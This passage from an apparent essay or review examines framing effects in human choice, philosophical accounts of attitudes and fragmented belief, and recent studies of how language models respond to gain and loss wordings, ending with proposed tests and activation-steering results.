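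Anchoring, the tendency for people's answers to move towards a number they have just considered, is a harder case because it affects beliefs as well as payments. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which people first said whether they would pay more or less than a certain amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year. They then offered an average of $20 when that amount was $5, and $143 when it was $400. Numbers had a similar effect on estimates of the height of the tallest redwood. The pattern is strong and general, but it doesn't reflect an attitude to birds or trees, because answers move towards the number whatever the question is about.

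The framing effect seems to be about its object in a way that anchoring isn't. Participants in all four of DeKay's scenarios responded to the outcome that each option described, so the pattern generalises.

There is less evidence that the pattern lasts. In the 1992 experiment on prospect theory, students' valuations were partly stable from one session to the next, but they concerned money and the wording did not vary. Giving people the same version of the disease problem twice would be more informative.

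Framing affects ratings as well as choices, which is some evidence that whatever produces the effect shows up in several kinds of response. There is also some evidence that it combines with other attitudes. Reyna reports that the effect disappears when people expect the outcome to repeat many times, which suggests that they took account of a belief about luck.

The example of the damaged ship, where saving 200 of the crew achieves nothing, would be a more direct test. If most people still chose the certain rescue, the case that they have an attitude to human life would be much weaker.

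### The thermostat and the general value

Critics can still object that a predictable pattern is not enough for an attitude, because simple devices show one too. A thermostat may turn on the heating whenever its sensor falls below 20°C, and do so for years, but hardly anyone thinks it wants the room to be warm. Its response even depends on something like format, since a lamp next to the sensor will keep the heating off in a freezing room.

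A thermostat has only one response to the cold and can't connect it to anything else. A person who wants to be warm can also close a window, put on a jumper or go to a friend's house, and will do none of these if she is about to leave for the airport. The four tests check for this flexibility. Engineers could build a heating system that passed more of them, so the difference between a thermostat and a person who wants to be warm may be one of degree. That troubles me less because people answer framing problems more flexibly than a thermostat responds to the cold, adjusting their answers to negations and repeated outcomes.

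The objection about general values is harder to answer. The only thing that stays the same across the two versions may be a belief that saving lives is good, not a preference between these two programmes. Weisel and Zultan (2022) make a similar point about framing in general, distinguishing preferences over specific outcomes from preferences over aspects of outcomes. They argue that framing mostly works through ordinary trade-offs between aspects. For example, a traveller who likes cheap flights and hates early mornings has one preference about price and another about time, rather than two conflicting preferences about a cheap flight at 6 a.m. An advertisement can draw her attention to either the price or the time.

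This seems largely right about the disease problem, and it fits the gist account. But the comparison with the flight is imperfect, because a flight's price and departure time can vary separately. In the disease problem, the number of deaths is fixed once we know how many of the 600 people survive, so a reader who weighs "some live" against "some die" is counting the same fact twice.

A general value is still an attitude. The objection therefore supports only the conclusion that people can have a lasting attitude that helps to explain their answers without having an earlier preference between the programmes.

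### From preferences to beliefs

A belief arguably shouldn't depend on how something is described, even if a preference can. Kahneman and colleagues mention the philosophers' example of the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can reasonably believe one is brighter than the other. Once she finds out, she has to give up that belief, because a planet can't be brighter than itself.

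The shopper knows that meat with 5% fat is 95% fat-free. She would be wrong about the meat if she believed that one package contained less fat than the other, but it's less clear what she has got wrong if she merely likes one description better. Beliefs have to fit the facts, which are the same under both descriptions, but no similar fact about the meat settles how much she should like it.

However, people can't act on valuations that vary without limit. The shopper has to decide whether to buy the package, and an official has to carry out one programme or the other. The closer a valuation comes to a decision, the more reason a person has to settle on one answer. Kahneman and colleagues' account is also about how people evaluate things, not how they should, so it doesn't show that the shopper is reasonable.

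A conflict between two answers also does not show that someone has no beliefs. If a person agreed that 200 of the 600 people will live but denied that 400 will die, we would normally assume that she had not done the subtraction. The argument's first premise is therefore doubtful even for beliefs, where it looks most plausible.

### What theories of belief imply

How we describe such a person depends partly on what we think a belief is. On a dispositional theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and feel in certain ways. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, draw on Eric Schwitzgebel's version, in which the relevant dispositions are those that ordinary people associate with the belief. One of his examples is Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but consistently makes racist spontaneous judgments about individuals.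 She has only some of the dispositions of a person who believes the races are equally intelligent, so Schwitzgebel describes her as in between believing it and not believing it.

The same approach gives a sensible result for the disease problem. Most readers presumably have nearly all the dispositions of someone who values human life. For example, they would be upset by the deaths and would want to know whether anything could prevent them. A reader who switches options between versions has only some of the dispositions of someone who prefers the sure option, because she would reject it in the death version. She therefore values life but only partly prefers the sure option.

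Interpretationists hold that a person's attitudes are whatever the best overall interpretation of her behaviour ascribes to her. They should therefore be fairly willing to ascribe attitudes to someone whose answers follow a pattern. Many more of her answers can be explained by supposing that she values lives and responds to the part of the outcome she reads about than by supposing that she answers at random. But the gist and valence accounts explain many of the same choices, so interpretationists may have to accept that there is sometimes no fact about which account describes her.

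On a representational theory, a belief requires a mental representation that plays the right part in a person's thinking. Predicting her answers is not enough, because the same answers could come from a stored value or from a habit of following pleasant words. This theory is therefore the most demanding of the three, and memory experiments matter most to it. A representationalist can accept that people store a value such as "saving lives is good", but would want evidence of a stored preference before ascribing one.

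Elga and Rayo give a reason not to require that attitudes be stored. They borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which customers want their books quickly and don't care whether the seller keeps them in a warehouse or prints them on demand. Similarly, when we explain what a person does, she may count as having a piece of information if she can produce it quickly when she needs it. This weakens the inference from "she constructed her preference while answering" to "she had no preference before". But the analogy works best when the seller prints the same book however the customer words the order, and in the disease problem the wording affects which preference people produce.

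How information is stored matters less if we want to compare minds that work differently. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of aliens who might share information despite having nothing else in common. Language models raise the same question of whether systems that work differently can share information.

### Fragmented minds

Elga and Rayo propose that to explain what someone does, we have to say both what she believes and when she can use each belief. In their example, Jack can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. Whether we say that he believes this or that he doesn't, we wrongly predict one of his answers.

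In another example, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a fat man without a beard. She never hesitates, so it would be wrong to call her undecided. Elga and Rayo represent her with an access table, which lists the information she uses in each kind of situation.

Jack's case is a poor model for the disease problem, because people can have the same facts available in both versions and still show a framing effect, as Chick's participants did. But Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, note that each row of an access table could also include a set of values. A reader who switches might then have this table:

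| Situation | What she takes to be true | What matters most to her |
|---|---|---|
| The programmes are described in terms of lives saved | The sure option leaves 200 alive and 400 dead | Making certain that some people live |
| The programmes are described in terms of deaths | The sure option leaves 200 alive and 400 dead | Keeping a chance that nobody dies |

Elga and Rayo hold that a person should do whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for her situation. By that rule, this reader chooses correctly both times.

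Anyone's choices would look correct if we added enough rows to the table. Elga and Rayo therefore say that the situations should be specific enough to predict what a person does but broad enough to describe her systematically. A table with a separate row for each of the 18 versions in DeKay's experiment would only repeat the results. Two rows and a rule for how negation weakens a description would predict most of them, which comes much closer to describing an attitude.

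It is also unclear what kinds of rational assessment, if any, would apply to fragmented values, a question Egan raises in his *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021). With beliefs, the reason to bring the fragments together is obvious. If Jack connects the name with the apartment, he can greet his neighbour properly, and the facts determine which name is right. But the reader of the disease problem can put her two rows side by side and still not know which should take priority. This may be why Kahneman found people "dumbfounded" when they had seen both versions.

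The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers fragmentation models promising but "a crude simplification". His example is a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate because he fails to access what he knows. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach, which explains limited access by how people process representations. Fuzzy-trace theory seems closer to that approach, since it assumes that people apply a single concern for life to different gists. It explains the reader's switch without giving her two sets of values, so it is the simpler account as long as she cares about the same thing in both versions.

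### Whether the pattern can be rational

Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, sets out and criticises Bermúdez's argument that some framing effects are rational.

If a person's preferences go in a circle, then whatever she chooses, there is something she would rather have. The preferences that Bermúdez calls "quasi-cyclical" depend on how the options are framed. Macbeth, for example, would rather fulfill his duty to King Duncan than murder him. He would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. He knows that taking the throne means murdering Duncan, and that fulfilling his duty means backing away. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be an appropriate response to conflicting reasons, as long as the frames are consistent with each other and don't rest on false beliefs.

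Bermúdez's critics mostly accept the conflict but deny that it is between preferences. Dohrn points out that Macbeth can want to be king and also want to be loyal, as orthodox theorists allow. But preferences are more closely connected to action than desires are. If Macbeth deliberately kills Duncan, it is odd to say that he preferred not to. Bermúdez cites Macbeth's later remorse as a sign that he kept both preferences, but Dohrn replies that Macbeth may have changed his mind or still have conflicting desires. This reply is persuasive, though Dohrn admits that the dispute could turn into one about how to use the word "preference".

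In *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, Fisher (2022) objects that people in Bermúdez's examples know that both frames describe the same outcome. They can therefore think about the outcome itself, and it is hard to see why their preferences should apply only to framed versions of it. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) criticizes Bermúdez for saying too little about whether the frames in experiments are equivalent.

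Bermúdez's defence fits Macbeth better than it fits the disease problem. Loyalty and courage are different reasons, and Macbeth would miss something important if he ignored either. In the disease problem, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" both appeal to the same reason, the value of life. Most participants also see only one version, so they never consider both frames together as Macbeth does.

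Dohrn's test for ascribing a preference raises a further problem for these participants. He would ascribe one to a person who chooses carefully and doesn't ignore any fact that would influence her choice. Someone who takes the sure option because 200 people will live, but would have rejected it if she had thought about the 400 deaths, fails this test, so her choice doesn't show which programme she prefers.

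Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, offer a defence that suits her better. They reject the assumption that a rational person must rank every pair of options or find them exactly equal. Someone might value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having a precise price. Her values might also conflict, like those of the young man in Sartre's example, who was torn between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither option is better by her own values, her choice can depend on the wording without being a bad one.

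Many readers of the disease problem could be in this position. Sher and McKenzie defend these readers' answers as reasonable by accepting that the readers have no preference between the programmes, without denying that they care about life.

The view that a predictable pattern is enough for an attitude works best for a single choice. Suppose an official starts with the gamble, which has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people. An adviser describes the options in terms of lives saved, and she switches to the sure option. Another adviser then describes the sure option in terms of deaths and offers a new gamble with only a 32% chance that nobody dies, and she takes it. She has ended up with a worse gamble than she started with, saving 192 people on average instead of 200. To avoid this, she would have to remember the first gamble and compare it directly with the second, whatever words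 the advisers used.

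## Framing effects in language models

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, also choose differently when the wording of a problem changes. Unlike a person, a model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give it both versions of a problem dozens of times without its earlier answers influencing later ones.

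In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices from six models that answered without working through the problem first. The scenarios were an outbreak threatening 600 people, a storm threatening 600 units of city equipment, a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest and a threat to a $600,000 reserve fund. Each scenario offered a sure option that kept a third of what was at risk and a gamble that kept everything or nothing. Each appeared in both gain and loss wordings, so the outbreak's sure option was described as either saving 200 people or letting 400 die.

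When given only the problem, all six models chose the sure option less often under the loss wording. The gap between wordings ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick. In four of the models, the gap exceeded the 50 points found in the 1981 study and was far larger than the 22 to 26 points typical of people.

| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
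|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

(The percentages are for runs without cards. Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding.)

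### Letting the models read more

The cards in the table gave extra information about the two options. There were seven, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and a model could open up to two, three or four of them before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points without cards to 4 points with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, but rose to 66 with four.

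Information may have made most models less sensitive to wording, but there are two other explanations for the smaller gap between the gain and loss wordings. One is that most of the cards favoured the sure option. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble took two weeks to work and had unknown side effects. The models already chose the sure option nearly every time under the gain wording, so cards favouring it would mainly change their choices under the loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

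The other explanation is the prompt format. Without cards, a model answered in one step, but with cards it first selected cards and then made its choice. Comparing a limit of two cards with a limit of four avoids this problem because the format was the same. From the lower limit to the higher, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

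The cards also gave the models both wordings, since "Benefits" described what each option would save and "Worst case" described what it would lose. With a limit of four cards, GPT-4o-mini opened "Worst case" in 95% of its runs and "Benefits" in 86%, yet its gap was still 66 points. Access to both descriptions of the same outcome was not enough to make this model consistent.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario. When the sure option let 400 people die, GPT-4.1 chose it in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario and wording. The outbreak closely resembles the disease problem, so the models' training data may have included something like it, but the models may also have responded to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

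Paraphrasing the scenarios also changed the size of the gap. Each original scenario had two paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, a model's gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Sampling noise could explain a difference of a few points but not one of 50. A figure such as 79 points therefore measures one model's response to particular sentences, and it might have been quite different with other sentences.

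Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State. When the students opened at most one card before deciding, they took the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. There was no clear gap when they opened more. This looks like the pattern in several of the models, but the students chose how many cards to open. They also saw each topic in only one wording, with the gain scenarios always first, so the gap could partly reflect the topics or the order.

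### Reasoning models and conversational models

All six of those models answered as conversational models, which mainly reply directly. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, seem at first immune to framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and reports that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models were not. The reasoning models included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the conversational models included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5.

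However, their experiment changed gains into losses rather than describing the same outcomes in two ways. In one problem, the gain version offered $3,500 for certain or an 80% chance of $5,000, and the loss version put the word "lose" in front of the same amounts. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different events, so a sensible person can treat them differently. Someone who wants the most money on average should take the gamble in the gain version, where it wins an average of $4,000, and the sure option in the loss version, where the gamble loses an average of $4,000.

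Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency therefore rewards a reversal. If p is the share of runs in which a respondent picks a given option, the score is

1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

averaged over the problems. A score of 1 is perfect. Four imaginary respondents would score as follows on the $3,500 problem.

| Respondent | Gambles in the gain version | Gambles in the loss version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
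| Maximises the average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always gambles | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Someone who follows the 1992 prospect-theory formulas, taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss, gets the same perfect score as someone who considers only the average or someone who tosses a coin. This may help explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. They treated the 360 people as a single respondent, and a fairly evenly split group will score well however its members decide.

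A low score means a model tends to pick the same option whether the money is won or lost. It could do so for reasons unrelated to gains and losses. For instance, a model that always picked the option listed first would score 0, and option order strongly affected the conversational models. The study is therefore weak evidence about the kind of framing effect seen in the disease problem.

There is better evidence that reasoning models follow the average payoff. The choices of the three leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. But we can't infer from this what a reasoning model would do in the disease problem, where both options have the same average outcome.

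The format of the options affected all the models, but it affected reasoning models less. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the leading conversational models moved much further from the average payoff. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, though several smaller reasoning models changed a lot.

#### What training contributes

To find out where the difference comes from, Ge and colleagues compared open models, whose developers publish versions with different training. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the leading reasoning models, while the instruction-following versions did not. In the Olmo 3 family, they also tested versions saved partway through training. The later stages had no systematic effect, so Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise in the first stage of fine-tuning,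 when a model learns from example answers.

The conversational 7B version of Olmo 3 complicates this explanation. Its fine-tuning began from a version that had already been through that first stage of reasoning training, but it still behaved like a conversational model. Training in mathematical reasoning therefore seems to matter, but its effect apparently doesn't always last. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may also come from working through each problem as they answer it, and comparing pairs of finished models can't separate this from the effect of training.

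### The same probability in two wordings

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives reasoning models a better test by keeping the facts the same across wordings. It uses 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. A prompt might mention a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not getting it, and the model had to recommend an action by answering yes, no or uncertain.

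Across seven models, changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, at 63.3%, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, at 21.6%. GPT-5 did so in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Ge and colleagues' reasoning models, in 32.6%.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in more conversational language, running each prompt three times. Three models gave different answers in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when it differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation between wordings in only 14.1% of cases this time, so its sensitivity may depend a lot on the prompt. GPT-5 wasn't included in this repeat, so it's unclear how much of its 33.4% was ordinary variation between runs.

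Only 0.63% of cases went from yes to no or the reverse. But 92% of all changes went from uncertain to no or from yes to uncertain when the wording became negative, a one-sided pattern that random variation would not produce. The wording also affected the models' risk ratings about five times as much when an action's chance of success was 20% as when it was 80%.

Negative wording made these models more cautious, but in the outbreak problem it made models gamble. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the negative wording in the advice prompts described the action the model was judging, whereas in the outbreak problem it described the sure option as certain deaths, so avoiding those deaths meant taking the gamble.

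Zhang and colleagues reduced changes in the recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary variation, by stating both probabilities. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced changes only to 22.8%. Stating both is a useful precaution for anyone who asks a model for advice, but we learn less from it about how models handle wording, because it leaves little difference between the prompts.

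### Two verdicts on prospect theory

Kenneth Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, concludes that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. An earlier version was titled *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*.

Payne gave stories to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, testing Claude both with and without its reasoning mode. Each story offered a choice between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two, all worth half a point on average. He scored these choices 0, 1 and 2 for risk, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average score in the loss version. A positive number means the model took more risks when it was losing.

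| Story | Average effect over the five models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

Payne's two largest effects, which ran in opposite directions, were both in civilian stories, so his results don't support his claim that military stories produced far larger effects than civilian ones. A fairer summary is that the models took more risks when losing in sport and in territorial conflicts, and fewer when their careers were in decline.

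Most of these stories also changed more than the wording. With two minutes left in the championship game, the team was tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach whose team is 15 points behind has an ordinary reason to try something desperate. The border dispute is closer to a framing problem, because both versions have the same background and differ mainly in whether the leader should defend territory or gain it.

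The reasoning models were no less affected by framing than the others. According to Payne, o3 correctly calculated the averages in about 85% of its military decisions, but it still took more risks in the loss version of the border dispute. When he replaced the stories with mathematical notation, both o3 and GPT-4o were indifferent in almost every run, and when they had to choose, they always took the guaranteed half point. This suggests that the stories mattered, but o3 treated a linear value function as given in its written reasoning, and if the problem specified one, indifference was the correct answer.

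Wang and colleagues gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries without stories, repeated each pair 256 times, and fitted the value and weighting functions of prospect theory to the choices. They counted a fit as reliable if its predictions were off by at most 20 percentage points on average and were sufficiently better than guessing. Five of the seven models met both criteria, so "fails" is too strong a word for this part of the results.

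But the fitted values often differed from those of people. Loss aversion, λ, was 2.63 in the human study that supplied the lotteries. Among the five models that passed, it ranged from 0.01 (ignoring losses almost completely) to 4.00. The values also changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", chosen to match how each model interpreted them. For Qwen2.5-32B, λ rose from 1.21 to 1.82 when both lotteries used words. The phrases matched the probabilities only approximately, but such shifts make it hard to treat λ as a stable trait of the model.

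The two studies reached different verdicts mainly because they tested different things. Payne tested only the prediction that models take more risks when they are losing, and a model can do this without following the theory's formulas. Wang and colleagues tested the formulas but never described the same outcome as both a gain and a loss, so their results provide little evidence about framing. They also told the models not to calculate averages. Five of their seven models were small open ones, while Payne's were at or near the frontier when released. The larger models generally fitted the theory better.

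Even a good fit to prospect theory would not show that a model chooses as people do. If the theory's curves are replaced with straight lines, which it allows as a special case, it describes a model that always maximises the average payoff. Ge and colleagues found that the theory fitted GPT-5.1 almost perfectly, but their best estimate of that model's value exponent, 0.87, fell outside the 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. Very different curves evidently predicted the same few choices equally well.

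### A vote on survival

Wording can also matter when both versions mention life and death. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked models to vote for A or B. A voters survive, and B voters die unless at least half of the voters choose B. One prompt began with the statement that a person who chooses A will survive. The other described what happens to each group of voters and included the fact that everyone survives if most people choose B.

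All eight families of models voted for B more often with the second prompt. The increase was 18 percentage points for Grok and 90 for Claude, whose models voted for B in 3 of 40 runs with the first prompt and 39 of 40 with the second. The rules are the same in both prompts, except that the second doesn't cover an exact tie.

This contrast is between one person's survival and everyone's, not between gains and losses. A model might also have good reason to expect other voters to choose B after a prompt that mentions everyone surviving. The exact effect sizes are uncertain, because each model answered each prompt only five times and the paper's model counts don't match its run counts. For example, it lists 14 DeepSeek models but reports only 30 runs per prompt, enough for six. Still, a shift from 3 to 39 out of 40 is too large to be due to chance.

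### How far the results apply to newer models

These results may not carry over to newer models. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their experiment in November 2026 on models that were already old. The newest models in any of these studies include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since.

Earlier trends don't show how the stronger models will behave. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more advanced models of the GPT-4 generation gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus matched the usual human answer on four of six such questions, and the older Claude 2 on one. Reasoning training seems to have pushed later models the other way, towards choosing by average payoff.

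None of these experiments asked a reasoning model to choose between a sure option and a gamble, with the same outcomes worded once as gains and once as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios already exist in both wordings, so running them on current reasoning models would be an easy way to test this.

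## Whether a model's framing effects show gist or imitation

Even if a current reasoning model showed the usual framing effect, we wouldn't know what produced it. A model that picks the sure option when 200 people "will be saved" and the gamble when 400 "will die" could be following the positive or negative tone of the words, or reproducing the answers people give in its training text. It could also be applying a stable evaluation to a gist representation of the options, which would make its answers much more like a format-bound attitude.

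### The case for each explanation

The best evidence for word polarity is that irrelevant tone can influence a model's choices. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on fictional restaurant reviews, then had it choose repeatedly between a safe bond and a risky stock. It chose the stock 51% of the time after training on positive reviews and 42% after training on negative ones. Restaurant meals carry no information about stocks, so the tone probably made the difference. But the tone wasn't attached to either option, so this is closer to general optimism than to a rule of picking whichever option sounds better.

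The imitation explanation has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, the model was trained on the disease problem and its usual answers, and repeats those answers. The size of the models' framing effects doesn't count against this. A model that always gave the most common human answer would choose the sure option every time under the survival wording and never under the death wording, a gap of 100 percentage points, even if the gap among the people it copied was only 50. But recall of one famous problem can't fully explain the effects, because models also respond to wording in problems about storms, wildfires and reserve funds, and in Wang and Zhang's vote on survival.

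In the broad version, models pick up human habits of judgment from language in general. Payne favours this view and points out that proverbs contain something like prospect theory. "A bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" is advice to be cautious with gains, and "desperate times call for desperate measures" is advice to take risks when things are going badly. His stories were new, so the models could not have seen them, yet several produced the usual framing effect.

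But if models are imitating people, they often do it badly. Among the leading models that Ge and colleagues tested, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prompted five models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 1.9 or 6.1 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other, depending on the prompting method.

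The gist explanation is based on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which models convert text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Mar and Liu (2022), in *From Cognitive to Computational Modeling*, treated embeddings as gist representations in a program that predicts how people will answer framing problems. Models' training text also contains many statements that saving lives is good, so models could have both things that fuzzy-trace theory requires, a simplified representation and a value to apply to it. This would explain why the effect appears with such different subjects, but word polarity would also explain it.

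### Tests that would separate them

Deletion tests would help show whether a model is recalling the disease problem. In people, the framing effect largely vanishes when researchers delete the zero part of the gamble. A model that relied on gist or word polarity should behave the same way. A model that repeated the famous answers from memory might still show the effect, because the rest of the text would resemble the original problem. The test would need new content, since the training data may include published deletion tests and their results.

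Separating gist from polarity requires a case in which a negative word describes a good outcome. Suppose 600 rats are eating the eggs of a rare seabird on an island. In one version, the sure option is that 200 rats will die, and the gamble is a one-in-three chance that all 600 will die and a two-in-three chance that none will. The other version describes the same outcomes by how many rats survive. A model that wants to protect the birds and relies on gist should choose the sure option in the death version, because some rats dying is better than the risk that none die. In the survival version, it should choose the gamble for the chance that no rats survive. A model that follows word polarity should do the opposite in both versions.

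Another test would replace the numbers with words such as "some" and "many", as Reyna and Brainerd did with people. If a model shows the framing effect because it recognises the disease problem, the effect should shrink without the familiar 200, 400 and 600.

| Explanation | Zero part deleted | Numbers replaced by words | Rats, death version | Rats, survival version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word polarity | No effect | Effect remains | Gamble | Sure option |
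| Recall of the disease problem | Effect remains | Smaller effect | Gamble | Sure option |
| Stable evaluation of the gist | No effect | Effect remains | Sure option | Gamble |

The table leaves out broad imitation, which predicts that the model will do whatever people would do. The rat test assumes that the model gives more weight to the seabirds than to the rats. Researchers should check this before running it by asking the model to choose between outcomes that are certain.

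The studies of language models discussed here tested whether choices stay the same when a paraphrase keeps the frame. If a model has a stable evaluation of the gist, its choices should stay the same, because a good paraphrase has the same gist. None of the studies ran a deletion test, removed the numbers from a gain-loss problem or used a case like the rats.

The results give little support to the gist explanation. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, paraphrasing greatly changed some models' framing effects. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that plain paraphrases of a scenario changed 18 to 22% of choices in three small open models. In two of the models, most of these changes came with a shift of at least 15 percentage points in the probability of choosing an option, so they weren't just small shifts between nearly tied options.

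Translating the scenario is a more demanding version of the same test. In Payne's border dispute scenario, the models never chose the most aggressive option in 240 English decisions, but chose it in 12 of 245 French ones. The difference is small, and the translation may have changed the story slightly, but the result fits the idea that models pick up different habits from different languages.

### Gist-like memory in models

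Psychologists often study gist with lists of related words. After reading "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired", people wrongly remember "sleep" about 55% of the time, apparently because it fits the gist of the list. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) converted 24 such lists into embeddings and found that the missing theme words, such as "sleep", lay among the words on the list, while unrelated words lay further away. Embeddings therefore contain the kind of similarity that could produce these false memories.

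Language models don't seem to make this mistake, however. According to *The Price of Meaning* (2026), a memory system that searched embeddings wrongly recognised 58.3% of the theme words, but language models recognised none of them. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave models 12 lists and then asked about 168 words one at a time. The larger models did not falsely report the theme words either.

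This is weak evidence against gist, because the lists were still in the conversation and the models could use the exact words. A person who remembers the exact list can also reject "sleep" while knowing what the list was about.

A better memory test would ask models to accept any word that fits the meaning of the list, as some experiments with people do. Researchers could then check whether repeating the words has a different effect from adding more words on the same theme. As with people, they would still need the choice problems to show that a model chooses by gist.

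### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. For the disease problem, they could look for a representation that the survival and death versions share, such as one of 200 people alive and 400 dead. They could also look for an evaluation of human life that the model applies to both versions. If editing that evaluation weakened the framing effect in both versions, the gist explanation would have much stronger support. None of these studies ran this test with gain and loss versions of the same option, but several ran parts of it with other kinds of wording.

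Hwang and colleagues rewrote scenarios to stress different values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid details. Stressing different values changed 36 to 47% of choices, roughly twice as many as plain paraphrases. Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. But the value rewrites are closer to emphasis framing than to the disease problem. One described a post with harmful ideology as "a contested idea raising an open debate", which isn't equivalent.

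Cases in which the models' choice changed began to differ sharply from the others only in the middle to late layers. The measure tracked how strongly each layer favoured the answer "A" or "B", and such a preference may well appear late whatever caused it. The late difference therefore might not show that the models represented the facts similarly at first and evaluated them differently later.

Hwang and colleagues then told the models to rely on their core values, pushed the activations in a direction taken from each model's response to a question about its values, and removed the four directions that varied most with time and vividness wording. Used together, these interventions reduced the share of changed choices from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral.

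The third step mattered for time wording in Llama, where leaving it out raised the share of changed choices from 13.3% to 45.6%. However, the removed directions may carry something simpler than gist, such as a sense of urgency. When the researchers translated the effects of time wording back into vocabulary, they found words such as "immediate" and "instantly". *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) similarly reports that subtracting directions linked to framing changed how several models responded.

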